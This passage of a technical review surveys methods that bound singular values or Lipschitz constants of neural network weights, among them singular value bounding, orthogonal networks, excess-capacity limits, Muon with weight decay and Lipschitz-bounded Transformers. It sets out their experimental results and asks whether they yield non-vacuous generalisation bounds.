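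*Improving training of deep neural networks via Singular Value Bounding* (Jia, 2016) addresses the conflict with BN. The method starts from orthogonal matrices and, usually once per epoch, moves every singular value back into the band from 1/(1 + ε) to 1 + ε. But BN multiplies the output of unit k by rₖ, the unit's gain divided by the standard deviation of its output. If the rows of the raw weight matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, the singular values of the effective weights, which include this scaling, are the values |rₖ|. A single unit with rₖ = 50 therefore gives the effective weights a spectral norm of at least 50, although the raw matrix has a spectral norm of 1.

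Jia's bounded batch normalisation therefore limits the ratios rₖ as well. Let α be the average ratio in a layer. Whenever rₖ/α falls outside the range from 1/(1 + ε̃) to 1 + ε̃, the method resets the gain so that rₖ/α equals the nearest limit. For example, if ε̃ = 1 and the ratios are 1, 2 and 9, then α is 4, the permitted ratios are from 2 to 8, and the new ratios are 2, 2 and 8.

This limits how unequal the singular values of a layer can be, but not how large they are, because α stays free. Jia leaves it free so that each layer can have its own feature scale. With ε = 0.5 and ε̃ = 1, the effective singular values lie between α/3 and 3α. Limiting the product of the spectral norms would require limiting α too.

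Such a limit can conflict with the normalisation. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the effective spectral norm in a plain ReLU network with BN is at least 1.71 in every layer if all gains are equal. To bring it down to 1, the gains would have to shrink by a factor of 1.71 from each layer to the next.

The method lowered test error in Jia's experiments on CIFAR-10. The figures for the plain networks are the best over several band widths, and those for the residual network are averages over five runs.

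| Network | BN only | Bounded singular values | Bounded singular values and bounded BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 20 layers | 9.21% | 8.03% | 7.85% |
| Plain, 38 layers | 12.08% | 9.90% | 9.66% |
| Residual, 68 layers | 6.22% | 5.79% | 5.49% |

These improvements may come from easier training instead of a smaller generalisation gap. The 38-layer plain network did worse than the 20-layer one, which Jia attributes to the difficulty of training deeper networks, and bounding the singular values helped the deeper network more. The band is also too wide to keep the product of the layers' largest singular values small. With ε = 0.5, that product can reach 1.5⁶⁸, or about 9 × 10¹¹, in a chain of 68 layers, even before BN rescales the weights.

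### A bound for orthogonal networks

Jia, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks*, give a theoretical argument for equal singular values. They use the partition bound of Xu and Mannor and cover the data with balls of diameter a. For a loss between 0 and 1, the first version of their bound limits the gap to

$$\Lambda\left(a+2R_0\left|\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i-1\right|\right)+\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad N=K\left(\frac{2c}{a}\right)^{d}.$$

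Here Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the network's output, K is the number of classes, d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, and c describes the surface's size. The term containing the product measures how much the network can stretch distances, and is zero when the product is 1.

This bound is not useful because the number of regions N is too large. With 50,000 examples, N must stay below about 36,000. For ten classes and data of dimension 10, this requires balls with a diameter of at least 0.88c, which is almost as wide as the data set. But the proof also requires the network to be linear inside every ball that contains a training example, so no ReLU may switch on or off there. In a network with thousands of hidden units, the balls must be far smaller to meet this condition.

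The main theorem of Jia and colleagues also accounts for error from contraction, which happens when the network moves images of different classes too close together. They prove that the part of the bound measuring changes in distance is smallest when all singular values of each weight matrix are equal. However, their lemma limiting contraction does not hold for ReLU networks in general. For example, in a network whose first weight matrix is the identity and whose second rotates vectors by 60 degrees clockwise, the input (1, −1) becomes (1, 0) after the first ReLU, (0.5, −0.87) after the rotation and (0.5, 0) after the second ReLU. Increasing the first input entry by 0.1 moves the output by only 0.05. Both matrices are orthogonal, so the lemma would require the output to move by at least 0.1.

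Orthogonality still guarantees that no layer stretches distances, and it satisfies the assumptions of some other theorems. Ledent and colleagues mention an earlier bound for convolutional networks that holds only for orthonormal filters, which typical architectures don't have.

In image classification experiments, Jia and colleagues found that orthogonality consistently improved test accuracy, especially with few training examples. Approximately orthogonal networks with bounded singular values did as well as strictly orthogonal ones and required much less computation. These results support the method, but the improvement may not come from the mechanism in the bound.

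### Excess capacity

Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, study how far the limits can be tightened before a network gets worse. They call the unneeded part of the network's complexity its excess capacity. They limit each layer's Lipschitz constant and how far its weights can move from their initial values, measured in a (2,1) norm that counts each filter once. They move the weights back towards the permitted set after every 15 training steps, with extra rounds at the end to ensure that the final network satisfies the limits.

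They trained a ResNet18 without BN on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each data set, they looked for the strictest limits that left the test error no worse than without limits. The table shows the median Lipschitz constant and distance across the layers, along with two upper bounds on the Rademacher complexity, one based on a product of norms and the other mainly on the number of parameters.

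| Data set | Limits | Lipschitz constant | Distance | Training error | Test error | Norm-based complexity | Parameter-based complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1.63 | 60 | 0% | 24% | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 880 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.80 | 50 | 6% | 21% | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 2.17 | 129 | 0% | 54% | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 930 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 0.80 | 70 | 36% | 52% | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 790 |
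| Tiny ImageNet | No | 3.05 | 287 | 0% | 62% | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 1,100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Yes | 0.80 | 130 | 41% | 62% | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 890 |

The norm-based complexity fell by a factor of about 56 on CIFAR-10 and about 50,000 on Tiny ImageNet. It is now similar on all three data sets, which means that much of the earlier difference between easy and hard tasks was not needed for the test accuracy. But the margin bound contains twice the complexity, so both versions remain vacuous. Even the smallest parameter-based value, 780, gives a bound of 156,000%.

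The generalisation gap on CIFAR-100 fell from 54 to 16 percentage points, but the test error fell by only 2 points. Almost all of the reduction in the gap came from a higher training error. On Tiny ImageNet, the test error did not improve.

The margins also shrank, but by less than the product of the norms. Graf and colleagues compare the networks at thresholds that give the same ramp loss on the training set. On CIFAR-10 this threshold is 11.2 without the limits and 1 with them. The bound still improves, as a rough calculation shows. A residual block with two layers of Lipschitz constant s magnifies changes in its input by at most 1 + s². Over the eight blocks of a ResNet18, this gives about 32,000 without the limits (s = 1.63) and 52 with them (s = 0.8). The product is about 610 times smaller and the margin 11 times smaller, so the ratio of product to margin falls by a factor of about 55.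 This is close to the measured reduction, although the calculation ignores the shorter distances and the special shortcuts between some blocks.

Graf and colleagues chose the limits using the test error, which is reasonable for finding out what is possible but may make the constrained networks' results look slightly better than they should. They removed BN because a Lipschitz limit could prevent it from normalising features with small variance. Removing it noticeably increased the test error, so the study does not show how much excess capacity a network with BN has.

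### Muon and weight decay

Muon, an optimiser used to train the weight matrices of several large language models, controls the size of each update instead of correcting the weights afterwards. It collects recent gradients in a momentum matrix with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then uses UVᵀ as the update, so every non-zero singular value of the update is 1. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications instead of computing the decomposition.

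Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show that Muon with weight decay also limits the weights. With learning rate η and weight decay of strength λ, a step first multiplies W by 1 − ηλ and then adds an update of spectral norm η. If the spectral norm of W is at most 1/λ, it satisfies

$$\lVert W_{\text{new}}\rVert \;\le\; (1-\eta\lambda)\,\frac1\lambda+\eta \;=\; \frac1\lambda ,$$

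so it stays within this limit. If the norm starts above 1/λ, the excess shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, it halves within about 350 steps. Under further assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that training converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the lowest loss within the limit.

This result is about optimisation, and the limits it gives are loose for generalisation bounds. With λ = 0.1, each matrix may have a spectral norm of up to 10, so the product of the norms across ten layers may reach 10¹⁰. A common variant multiplies the update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this factor is 12.8, which raises the limit at λ = 0.1 from 10 to 128.

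*Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026) modifies Muon to keep the spectral norm of each weight matrix constant. The modified optimiser, Muon++, removes from the update everything that acts on the matrix's largest singular direction. The largest singular value then stays the same, provided the step is too small for the second-largest to overtake it. In very wide matrices the two values can be almost equal, so a second version also rescales the weights after each step. The method is designed to let the same training settings work for models of different widths, not to reduce the generalisation gap.

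### Transformers with a Lipschitz limit

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) combines Muon with several of these methods. The size of a matrix is measured by how much it can magnify the root mean square of a vector's entries, which for a square matrix is the spectral norm. In small fully connected networks and Transformers, Muon reached a lower validation loss at a lower Lipschitz limit than AdamW, the usual optimiser for Transformers. Two of the fully connected networks, with Lipschitz limits of 15.2 and 7,619, each classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network with the lower limit was more robust to adversarial changes to the images.

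For Transformers, Newhouse and colleagues removed LN and all other normalisation of the features. They also replaced each residual connection with a weighted average of the input x and the block's output,

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\text{block}(x),$$

where N is the number of layers. If every block has Lipschitz constant 1, so does the average, and the limit does not grow with depth. In an ordinary residual connection, x + block(x) could double a change in every layer.

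The models had 145 million parameters, were trained on internet text, and were scored on how often they predicted the next token correctly. The table also includes LipsFormer, an earlier design that does not limit the weights during training.

| Model | Limit on each weight norm | Lipschitz limit of the network | Training tokens | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
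| Precise clipping | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| Approximate clipping | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Matching the ordinary baseline required a limit of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as many training tokens. A bound proportional to this number would be vacuous for any conceivable data set. Without LN, token norms can also grow from block to block when weight norms exceed 1, which raises the limit further.

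The Lipschitz limit of 10²⁶⁴ probably overstates the true magnification by a huge factor. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry of any feature vector was 160 in the model with this limit and 148,480 in the baseline. The weight limits made training possible without normalisation, since the same architecture diverged when Newhouse and colleagues removed them. Limiting the weights can therefore replace LN in keeping training stable, even when the resulting Lipschitz limit is useless for a generalisation bound.

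On the much smaller task of predicting Shakespeare's text character by character, a Lipschitz limit below 2 was enough for a Transformer to reach 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29. A published baseline, which may not have been well tuned, had a validation loss of 1.47.

A Transformer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 can be more than 21.2% accurate. If all the output scores of the model whose Lipschitz bound is 10²⁶⁴ were divided by 10²⁶³, the bound would fall to 10 but the model would rank the same token first, so its accuracy would still be 39.5%. However, the margins would shrink by the same factor as the bound, and the differences between scores would become so small that the model would assign almost the same probability to every token. Newhouse and colleagues do not rescale the scores this way because they want a small bound at every layer.
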